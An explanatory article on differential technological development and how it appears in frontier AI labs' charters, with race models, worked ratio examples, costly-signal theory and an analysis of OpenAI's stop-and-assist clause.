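# Differential technological development in frontier AI labs' charters and strategy statements

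## Where the idea came from and how it reached the AI labs

Differential technological development is a strategy for making new technology less dangerous by changing the order in which technologies arrive. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against the dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). The idea is now common among people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including many at the companies that build it. OpenAI's 2018 Charter and Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* both prioritize safety in a way that resembles Bostrom's strategy. Both companies also build some of the world's most capable AI systems, which raises the question of whether they limit that work because of the idea or merely use the idea to justify it.

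A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability yet reached. The strongest model available to ChatGPT or Claude subscribers is usually one. *Capabilities research* makes AI systems better at tasks in general, such as getting an assistant that could write one decent email to work through a week of unanswered ones. *Safety research* makes systems behave as intended, or shows whether they do. It might test whether the same assistant ever sends a message that its user told it to hold back. *Alignment research* is the part of safety research concerned with a system's goals and behaviour. The Charter defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A single system that handled an office's bookkeeping, contracts and software better than its staff would be close to AGI.

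### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom started from the premise that if a technology is feasible and would make a lot of money, probably nobody can prevent its development. The world has many independent powers and not much surveillance, and a technology that needs neither rare materials nor large factories is easy to hide. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough. A little illegal production of ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, does only a little harm. But a single breach of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could be terminal.

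People can influence how fast technologies develop and, possibly, in what order. Bostrom therefore defines differential technological development as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while hastening beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, this would mean speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean having defences in place before many independent powers can attack, because a secret is extremely hard to contain again once many people share it.

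Bostrom added in passing that how much "we" can affect depends on who "we" are. This matters a good deal for companies, because a government can cut funding for one field of research and increase it for another, while a company directly controls little besides its own pace.

The same passage also lists superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies worth speeding up. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with other dangers. It could advise on policy and shorten the interval between the arrival of dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The text that introduced differential technological development therefore contains a case for building powerful AI soon, which supports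 the suspicion that developers can use the idea to justify what they already want to do.

### What later writers changed

The version closest to what AI companies now promise came from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. In a passage quoted in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, they recommended that progress on AI safety "outpace our progress on the problems of AI capability", so that safe superhuman AI would come before any other kind. They were comparing two kinds of work on the same technology, whereas Bostrom had mostly compared different technologies, and they counted philosophical progress as well as engineering.

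In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom answered the objection that all such steering is futile. The objection rests on what he called the technological completion conjecture, the idea that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom thought the principle could survive even if something like this is true. In passages collected in the forum explainer *Differential technological development*, he argued that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. In 2002 he had wanted machine superintelligence to arrive early, but an outline of the book's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists slowing superintelligence among the policies that the principle helps to assess.

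In the same book, Bostrom described a temptation that AI developers will recognise. When a technology would bring a small benefit to its inventor and a larger harm to everybody, a mostly altruistic researcher may reason that somebody else will build it anyway, so they might as well collect the benefit. Bostrom parodied this reasoning with an announcement that a world-destroying device is on the way, followed by "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!" The reasoning holds only if the researcher's own work doesn't affect the timing or the outcome, whereas differential technological development rests on the assumption that it does.

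Toby Ord, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, brought the idea to a wider readership in *The Precipice* (2020). He put more emphasis on speeding up protective technologies, since stopping a risky one may be too hard. In *How can we save the world?* (2021), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Ord said that this could be worthwhile even if nobody slows the risky technology. His example was equipment that sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample. He suggested that doctors in Wuhan could have used a mature version to learn, within a day and for about £100, that they were dealing with an unknown relative of the SARS virus. The host proposed research into explaining what AI systems are doing as a counterpart, and Ord agreed because both technologies gather information and do not act on the world.

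*Differential technology development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg, later gave the idea a fuller academic treatment. It is addressed mainly to governments and research funders, though it mentions corporate social responsibility. It describes three kinds of technology that can counter risk-increasing ones. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture modifies a coal plant. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source, as vaccines do. Substitutes, such as solar power, deliver the same benefit at less risk. Most of what AI companies call safety research belongs to the first kind. It modifies a model, so someone must have a model to modify, and a developer can always cite that as a reason to keep building.

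The paper's claims became more modest with each revision. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* offers a "principle" of responsible innovation. By December 2023, Sandbrink and colleagues called the idea "one lens" for generating options that then need fuller consideration. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), replaced Bostrom's term in the title and abstract. Every version depends on someone being able to foresee what a technology will do and someone being able to alter its timing. The group judged both conditions "sometimes viable".

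### Slowing the dangerous, speeding up the protective

Bostrom's definition calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but slowing is much harder. Sandberg explains why in a later chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, with an argument about mistakes. Suppose that ten developers each have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe to start. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them starts it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Slowing a dangerous technology therefore requires nearly every developer to hold back, whereas speeding up a protective one requires only one willing funder, so having many independent deciders helps. Slowing is also harder politically, because researchers resist cuts to their own field but welcome new money for a neighbouring one.

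AI companies have mostly adopted the part of the idea that calls for speeding up protective work. They hire safety researchers and publish safety research, but their promises to slow their own models have been rarer and more heavily qualified. This changes the idea, because Ord had in mind people who can advance a protective technology without advancing the dangerous one. A company that makes gene sequencers, for example, does not normally breed viruses. A frontier AI developer does both kinds of work, and its safety research may keep up with the risk the company itself adds or fall behind it. Bostrom's principle concerns the relative timing of protective and dangerous technologies, which a large safety budget does not change by itself.

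The case against slowing is also weaker than Bostrom made it in 2002. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that locks on a house are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. Sandberg's survey of past bans supports a middle position. American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy, but a 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, adopted before any army had used them in battle, has broadly held. No ban in the survey was completely effective, but bans tended to work where the infrastructure was large, costly and visible, where few people wanted the technology, or where one body could decide and enforce.

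Frontier AI fits this pattern only in part. Training a frontier model takes enormous resources, which are hard to hide, but demand is intense and there are several developers. Nielsen also points out that small teams can often outdo a frontier system a few years after it appears. Restrictions at the frontier would therefore probably do little more than gain time, though that is what differential technological development is meant to do.

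### Can anyone sort technologies this way?

Nielsen's deeper worry is that people cannot reliably tell which technologies belong on which list. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looked purely defensive, would make nuclear war more likely, because a country that no longer feared retaliation might be readier to strike first. Some people told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive because they might help humans keep up with machines, while others found it just as obvious that the interfaces are a means of controlling people. Two entries on Bostrom's own list now look questionable: surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default, and superintelligence, which he suspects few people now regard as protective, though he has come to think it may prove essential for developing protections.

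The same doubt applies to AI safety work. AI companies often argue that they must build better systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this, but replies that doing so is also likely to be destabilising, because it leads to more capable systems that nobody has aligned. Risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks once they feel safer, could also offset the benefits of safety work. In the simple model of *Notes on risk compensation*, safety work done outside an AI lab raises the odds of survival if the lab has already fixed how capable its system will be. But a lab that can still adjust its plans may use the extra safety to justify a more powerful system, which cancels some or all of the gain.

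The best reply is Sandberg's. He concedes that foresight often fails. Soviet censors, for example, let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber. But Sandberg argues that foresight can still succeed in some conditions. The risk may follow from a defining feature of the technology, as the destructiveness of nuclear weapons followed from the energy in the nucleus. The technology may improve in small steps, so that current misuse gives a fair idea of future misuse. For instance, he expected language models to enable new scams simply by scaling up what earlier systems did. Or the technology may spread slowly enough for people to watch and respond, as they did with cars.

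AI is a difficult case by these standards, because Sandberg thinks general-purpose technologies are among the hardest to evaluate. He still finds the application to AI alignment "very clear", because disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone has a method of making it safe. The two judgements are compatible if one classifies aims rather than individual projects. It is hard to dispute that a reliable way of controlling powerful AI should exist before powerful AI does, but judging whether a particular training technique brings that closer or mainly makes a product good enough to sell is much more difficult. Nielsen's remedy is regular re-evaluation by independent judges from varied backgrounds, which a company assessing its own research cannot provide.

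### From Oxford to OpenAI and Anthropic

The idea is older than Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the institution most closely associated with it. Bostrom was at Yale when the 2002 paper appeared. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was the institute's founding director from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Ord and Sandberg worked there, as did several of the people behind the 2022 paper. One of the institute's main funders was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that draws chiefly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that the foundation also funded Sandbrink's doctoral research.

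The personal links to OpenAI are publicly documented. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. In 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers. Karnofsky was still on the board when the Charter came out. Helen Toner, who joined the board in 2021, had worked at Open Philanthropy and had been an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Oxford institute. Miles Brundage moved from the institute to OpenAI's policy staff in 2018.

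Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to research on existential risk, led its first large funding round, in which Moskovitz also invested. Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, and Karnofsky joined the company's staff in 2025. Jan Leike held a short fellowship at the institute in Oxford and spent several years at DeepMind, then worked on alignment at OpenAI from 2021 and at Anthropic from 2024.

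These links consist of acquaintance, funding and board seats. Bostrom's principle probably reached the labs through them, but the evidence is indirect. The Charter cites nobody, and Karnofsky's presence on the board does not show who proposed which sentence. The case is somewhat stronger for Anthropic, where one of the two people who had asked for safety to outpace capability was a director. The companies' founders could also have reached the idea without influence from Oxford. Sandberg finds an early form of it among the followers of Mozi in China's Warring States period, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and aided cities under attack, hoping to make conquest impractical.

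## What "safety faster than capabilities" means for one lab and for the whole field

A lab that promises to advance safety faster than capabilities may mean its own work or the whole field's. On the *firm-level reading*, a lab meets the aim if its own safety work grows faster than its own capabilities work. The ratio s/c should then rise, where s is the lab's yearly safety work and c is its yearly capabilities work. On the *field-level reading*, a lab meets the aim only if its existence and conduct make safety gain on capabilities across all developers. The relevant ratio is then S/C, where S and C are the yearly totals for the whole field. The right comparison is with what S/C would have been if the lab had never opened or had behaved differently, and last year's figure is only a rough guide to that.

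A lab can improve its own ratio of safety progress to capability progress while worsening the field's. It might double its safety team, for instance, but release products that prompt rivals to speed up their capabilities work. Conversely, a lab's ratio could fall but stay high enough to raise the field's average. A lab's own ratio is easier to check and within its control, but the field's ratio is closer to Bostrom's concern with the order in which technologies arrive. Companies don't always specify which they mean. In 2023, for example, OpenAI wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, without saying whose ratio.

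### Rates and levels

"Faster" refers to rates of growth. Suppose a lab has 2 people working on safety and 200 on capabilities, and a year later it has 6 and 400. Safety staff have tripled while capabilities staff have doubled, so the lab has done what it promised, even if six people are too few.

The question about levels is whether enough safety work will exist before a given capability arrives. Someone might hold that a reliable test for deceptive behaviour should exist before anybody builds a model that can run a company unattended. Muehlhauser and Salamon's recommendation included claims about both rates and levels, with the rate as the means and the level as the goal. A field that starts far behind can improve its ratio of safety to capabilities work every year and still reach dangerous capabilities unprepared. But a level is harder to promise than a rate, because nobody knows how much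 safety work is enough, while any lab can calculate a rate from its payroll.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model risk entirely in terms of levels. Two firms choose how quickly to advance their capabilities while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. Neither firm is in danger as long as the more capable one stays below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both risk a shared disaster, which becomes more likely the further above it goes. Neither firm can raise the threshold by spending more on safety, so a large safety budget doesn't justify moving too fast.

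### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the two readings differ. Suppose all AI developers together do 10 units of safety work and 90 units of capabilities work a year, where a unit might be a year's work by one research team. The field's ratio of safety to capabilities work is 10/90, or 0.11. A new lab then adds 8 units of safety work and 12 of capabilities work a year. Its own ratio is 0.67, six times the field's, and it raises the field's ratio to 18/102, or 0.18.

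Now suppose the new lab's products alarm the older labs, which respond with 60 more units of capabilities work. The field then does 18 units of safety work and 162 of capabilities work, so its ratio is back at 0.11, even though the new lab's own figures haven't changed.

Rivals may also copy the newcomer's safety practices, perhaps because their staff or customers ask for them. If the older labs add 4 units of safety work as a result, they can add up to 96 units of capabilities work before the field's ratio falls back to 0.11. In this field, that break-even amount is nine times the new safety work, including any the newcomer prompts at other labs, minus the newcomer's own capabilities work. It is 9 × 8 − 12 = 60 if rivals don't copy and 9 × 12 − 12 = 96 if they do.

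The multiplier of nine is the field's starting ratio of capabilities work to safety work, so the more a field neglects safety, the more racing a careful newcomer can set off before it does harm by this measure. In a field that did 20 units of safety work and 80 of capabilities work, the multiplier would be four, and the same lab would break even at only 20 units of racing. An argument for starting a careful lab could therefore be right when hardly anyone works on safety and wrong ten years later, if safety's share of the work has grown by then.

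Most of the disagreement about real labs concerns how much racing a lab provokes and how much safety work it inspires. Nobody can measure either directly, because that would require seeing the same years without the lab. The ratio of safety to capabilities work can also differ depending on whether one counts researchers, computing power or published papers, and none of these measures progress, since a hundred researchers may achieve less than ten.

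### Why time matters even at the same ratio

Suppose the field in this example starts from zero, and dangerous AI arrives once the field has done 1,000 units of capabilities work.

| Situation | Safety work a year | Capabilities work a year | Ratio | Years until 1,000 units of capabilities work | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new lab | 10 | 90 | 0.11 | 11.1 | 111 |
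| New lab, no reaction | 18 | 102 | 0.18 | 9.8 | 176 |
| New lab, rivals add 60 capabilities | 18 | 162 | 0.11 | 6.2 | 111 |
| New lab, rivals add 4 safety and 96 capabilities | 22 | 198 | 0.11 | 5.1 | 111 |

Wherever the ratio is 0.11, the field has done 111 units of safety work when the dangerous capability arrives. But the time available for that work can also matter. Suppose one essential piece of safety research takes eight calendar years, however many people work on it. At the original pace, it is finished about three years before dangerous AI arrives. At 162 units of capabilities work a year, dangerous AI arrives after 6.2 years, nearly two years before the research is finished.

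Safety research might need calendar time because researchers can identify some problems only after solving earlier ones. A hundred teams can test a hundred behaviours of a model at once, but they can't do the fourth step of a theory before the third. Some failures also appear only after people have used a system for a long time.

Gan (2026) built this into an economic model of AI labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the main version, half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the computing power for safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

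The case for delay depends on these assumptions. When Gan removed safety learning from the model, slowing down only lengthened people's exposure to dangerous systems, so it was never worthwhile. Gan also assumed that safety research would not become more or less productive as AI improved. A lab that expects its better models to speed up safety research would dispute that, and if it is right, a year of delay before those models exist is worth less than a year afterwards.

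### The 2013 race model

The worked example takes the rivals' reaction as given. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) tried to explain why competition would make developers less careful. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

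A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The parameter µ represents how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When µ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners, but when µ is small, a reckless team can win.

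Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ.
- If it wins, the chance of disaster is higher by ε. It wins with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

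The two balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1, the chance is one half, and adding a third team raises it to two thirds.

The other cases give the teams more information. A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the stronger it is. If everybody's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up: a leader just ahead of a rival takes hardly any precautions. For full enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

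| Teams and importance of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 teams, µ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four other teams than to beat one. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams would be to persuade groups to merge.

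The model also gives the surprising result that ignorance is always safer than information. When skill matters a lot, public information is the most dangerous, because a close runner-up is much more common than a field in which every team is weak. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private information.

The number of teams matters to the worked example because a new lab adds one more team. But every team in the model has the same motives, so the model can't represent a newcomer that cares more about safety than the others do. Safety is also a private choice in the model. A careful lab would hope to publish methods that make its rivals safer and to persuade them to slow down, but no team in the model can do either. The race also takes no time, has one winner and happens once. Armstrong and colleagues described the model as simplified and mentioned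 possible refinements, such as fuzzy information and different levels of enmity. A later paper, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), extends the model to study a promise by developers to share extremely large profits.

### Later models and an experiment

In Gan's model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capabilities research, and a catastrophe at one lab ruins them all. Before a lab accepts another month of delay, the delay has to reduce the total danger by some minimum amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. If one rule binds all the labs, the hurdle is r, the monthly cost of waiting. For a lab in a race it is

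Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The hurdle rises from r to Nr because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that it adds. The rest comes from the contest. With three labs and Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 0.25 per cent a month under a common rule and 8.3 per cent in a race.

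In Gan's model, three racing labs go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent. Gan took the racing figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the modelled contest to reproduce them, so they are not evidence of how fast real labs will go. The model adds the comparison between racing and coordination, which depends on the same assumptions. Two racing labs take about 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four take under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance.

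One of Gan's results shows that the ratio of safety to capabilities research can rise sharply while the risk of catastrophe falls much less. Suppose every lab must raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. Racing labs respond by raising the share for capabilities research from 50 to 75 per cent, an industry-wide case of the risk compensation described earlier. The ratio more than triples, from 0.10 to 0.33, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 per cent. If the labs also follow a common rule on speed, it falls to about 4 per cent.

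The model's predictions about how rivals react to one careful lab are less clear. Rivals slow down slightly in response if the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value, and speed up if it is small. In Gan's main case, a small slowdown by one lab leaves rivals' pace unchanged, and a large one makes them slow down by less than that lab does. The 60 units of provoked work in the worked example could therefore be far too high or far too low, and theory alone doesn't settle which.

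Fudenberg and Koh found that firms can end up *pacing* instead of racing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can catch up. Racing is the only equilibrium they found when the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' running profits are all low, and pacing is the only one when all three are high. In between, either can happen, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

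They also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them. The 2013 result that information is dangerous concerns a different situation, a single contest in which knowing that a rival is close gives the leader a reason to cut corners. When firms compete repeatedly, seeing a rival's progress probably helps because each can respond if the other speeds up. Frontier labs compete over many models and many years, so the 2026 result probably fits them better.

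In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people react to a rival. They paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. After at least five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

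The researchers had predicted that higher risk would make people more careful, but players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent behaved no more safely than those facing 60 per cent. A separate measure of people's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. In exploratory analyses, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. They were also more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent chose it. These findings give some support both to the fear that a lab provokes its rivals and to the hope that it can set an example. But the participants were individuals playing a short game, and each risked only their own setback, whereas a disaster caused by AI could harm everybody.

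### Costly signals

Nobody can observe what the world would be like without a given lab, so most of the available evidence concerns what the lab promised and did. A lab can easily make promises it doesn't intend to keep, so outsiders need to know which promises are evidence of its intentions. Scholars of international relations have studied the similar problem of how one state can tell whether another means what it says.

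A *costly signal* is an act or promise that would be damaging for someone who didn't mean it. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and one of the report's case studies covers companies that release large language models.

The report uses four types of signal from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by the political scientist Quek (2020). The types differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

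| Type | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the price? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Building facilities for testing models |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can earn the money back by keeping the promise | Investing in models that people can interpret |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing to account for how data centres use their chips |
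| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking the promise | Publicly committing to test models |

Real acts often combine several types of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. An AI lab that holds back a finished product, as Anthropic did with its first Claude model, loses revenue that it may never recover.

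With installment costs, the sender can sometimes stop paying. Quek argues that a promise to keep paying may need tied hands, meaning some penalty for stopping. An AI company's pledge to give safety researchers a share of computing power for several years has this weakness, because it costs almost nothing on the day of the announcement.

In Quek's experiments, all four types of signal made a sender more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. But the experiments measured whether people believed a signal, and a costly signal can still mislead. CSET warns that companies may see costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

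### Four tests for a lab's promises

When a lab says that it puts safety first, a reasonable starting question is whether it gave up anything, such as revenue, a lead over competitors, publicity, or computing power that could have trained a better product. Hiring safety researchers costs money, but the company may give up very little if they also make the product more reliable.

An act is weak evidence that the safety aim constrained anyone if a purely commercial company would have done the same thing. A company that cared only about profit would still stop its chatbot from insulting customers, and it might keep its methods secret to frustrate competitors. Such acts can still be sincere, since people often have more than one motive.

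A promise also needs to hold when keeping it means giving up more. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two reasons why it might not. The paper is about whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both reasons also apply to companies. The first is a *power shift*, in which the gains from breaking a promise outgrow the penalty. A small research organisation gives up little by promising not to race, but once it has a popular product, breaking that promise may be worth billions of dollars. The second is a *type shift*, in which the intentions behind the promise change, for instance under new leadership. A company may therefore break a promise that it meant when it made it. Years of keeping the promise while there was little to gain from breaking it are weak evidence that the company will keep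 it when there is much more to gain.

Finally, a safety commitment that outsiders can't check constrains a lab only weakly, because the lab faces consequences for breaking it only if somebody finds out. A lab can say that it delayed a model for safety reasons or gave its safety team enough computing power, but nobody else can tell whether it did without dates, figures or access for independent assessors. The commitment also needs specific wording. An outsider can identify a breach of "We will not release a model until these tests are complete", but not of "we will act responsibly".

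## OpenAI's Charter and the promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a small non-profit with no products. The Charter is about a page long and sets out four principles: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. It doesn't use Bostrom's term or include a promise that safety will advance faster than capabilities. Bostrom's concern with timing appears mainly as a worry that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI therefore promised, in what is known here as the *stop-and-assist clause*, to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was careful and close to building AGI first.

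### Safety research at the cutting edge

In the Charter, OpenAI commits to doing the research that would make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt it. Adoption matters when differential development is judged across the whole field, because a safety method improves safety at every lab that uses it. OpenAI also holds that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much of its AI research it published, and to make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important.

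These commitments can form a coherent strategy. A lab that shares its safety methods but withholds its methods for building stronger models applies Bostrom's idea within a single field. A leading lab also has the most advanced models to study, and governments are more likely to listen to it.

But staying at the cutting edge means advancing the capabilities that safety research has to keep up with, and it may prompt rivals to speed up. Publishing less may keep dangerous methods from spreading, the reason OpenAI gave for holding back the language model GPT-2 in 2019, but it also protects a commercial lead. The Charter sets no limit on how far capabilities may advance ahead of safety, so OpenAI could do all the safety research it promised while its ratio of safety to capabilities work fell every year.

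If OpenAI falls behind, two of its principles conflict. To keep its technical leadership it would have to catch up, but the stop-and-assist clause may require it to stop competing. Which principle applies depends only on whether development is "late-stage", and OpenAI didn't explain when the late stage begins.

### What the clause leaves open

The clause addresses a real problem, since fewer teams usually means less danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI, which in the model's terms declares low enmity. In the simplest case, with two teams and µ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes the danger, provided both teams' enmity falls.

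Whether the clause could have this effect depends on its terms, which are vague. It covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and the Charter doesn't explain whose values count or how anyone would judge them. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded with safety as its stated purpose, is an obvious candidate, while a secret weapons programme clearly wouldn't qualify. Google is harder to classify, and people tend to find reasons to distrust a competitor.

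The project must also be close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI's example of a typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Estimating that chance requires guessing at another company's unreleased work and agreeing on what would count as AGI. In the Charter's definition of AGI, "most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of what employers pay for.

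The Charter also doesn't say who decides. OpenAI planned to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", so the other project would also have to agree, and it might not want a competitor's help. Assistance could range from sharing safety research, which OpenAI promises to do anyway, to handing over its staff, chips and models. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, describes the clause as requiring OpenAI to donate its resources to the rival.

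### Microsoft's veto

When Microsoft was preparing to invest in OpenAI in 2019, Dario Amodei, a senior employee, gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to preserve what Amodei called "merge and assist." Altman agreed. As the deal was closing that June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud. This account is from a *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

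Amodei now runs a competitor, so his recollection is not neutral, but the contract term is better established than anyone's account of the argument about it. Even with a veto on mergers in place, OpenAI could still have stopped competing or shared what it knew about safety. But barely a year after the Charter appeared, an investor could block a merger, the fullest form of assistance.

The charter's promise to stop competing is easy to confuse with the AGI clause in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. That clause would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, but it didn't oblige OpenAI to help anyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the clause's wording over the years and concluded that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

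### Had a rival met the condition by 2026?

Some observers argued in 2026 that OpenAI should already have stopped competing. The blog post *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, summarised on the developer site daily.dev, cites Altman's predictions, which had come to put AGI roughly two years away, and public leaderboards, which ranked OpenAI's main models behind those of Anthropic and Google. If those companies count as value-aligned and safety-conscious, the charter's example trigger seems to be met.

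The argument has weak points. A leaderboard ranks released products, and the next release can change the order. Altman forecast when AGI would arrive, but the clause requires a judgement about who will build it. OpenAI could also deny that either rival shares its values, or point out that it gave the two-year figure only as an example of what a typical triggering condition "might be".

These replies protect OpenAI, but they make the promise nearly empty because OpenAI could give most of them in almost any circumstances. The example trigger also works badly in a close race. Suppose three labs, including OpenAI, are level, and each has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. If "success" means building AGI at all, all three meet the condition and none is clearly ahead. If it means building AGI first, each has at most a one-in-three chance, so none meets it. The clause is therefore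 clearest when one careful project has a long lead, although a narrow lead leaves less room for precautions.

### The ratio of safety to capability progress

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI came closest to promising that safety would outpace capabilities. It called talking about the two separately a "false dichotomy" and said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, but added that "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases".

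The two claims are compatible, but the second requires the distinction that the first plays down. Suppose each unit of capability progress brings *a* units of safety progress with it, and separate safety work adds *d* more. If *c* is capability progress, the ratio of safety to capability progress is

(ac + d)/c = a + d/c.

If a lab's only safety progress is a by-product of its capability work, *d* is zero and the ratio of safety to capability progress stays at *a* however fast the lab moves. With *a* = 0.1, *c* = 100 and *d* = 5, the ratio is 0.15. If capability progress (*c*) then doubles and separate safety work (*d*) doesn't grow, the ratio falls to 0.125. To raise it above 0.15, the lab must get more safety out of each advance or more than double its separate safety work. Anyone checking this would have to measure safety and capability progress separately.

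OpenAI gave no starting figure, target or method of measurement. Later that year it put a number on the computing power it pledged to a new Superalignment team, but that number measured an input, whereas the sentence was about progress.

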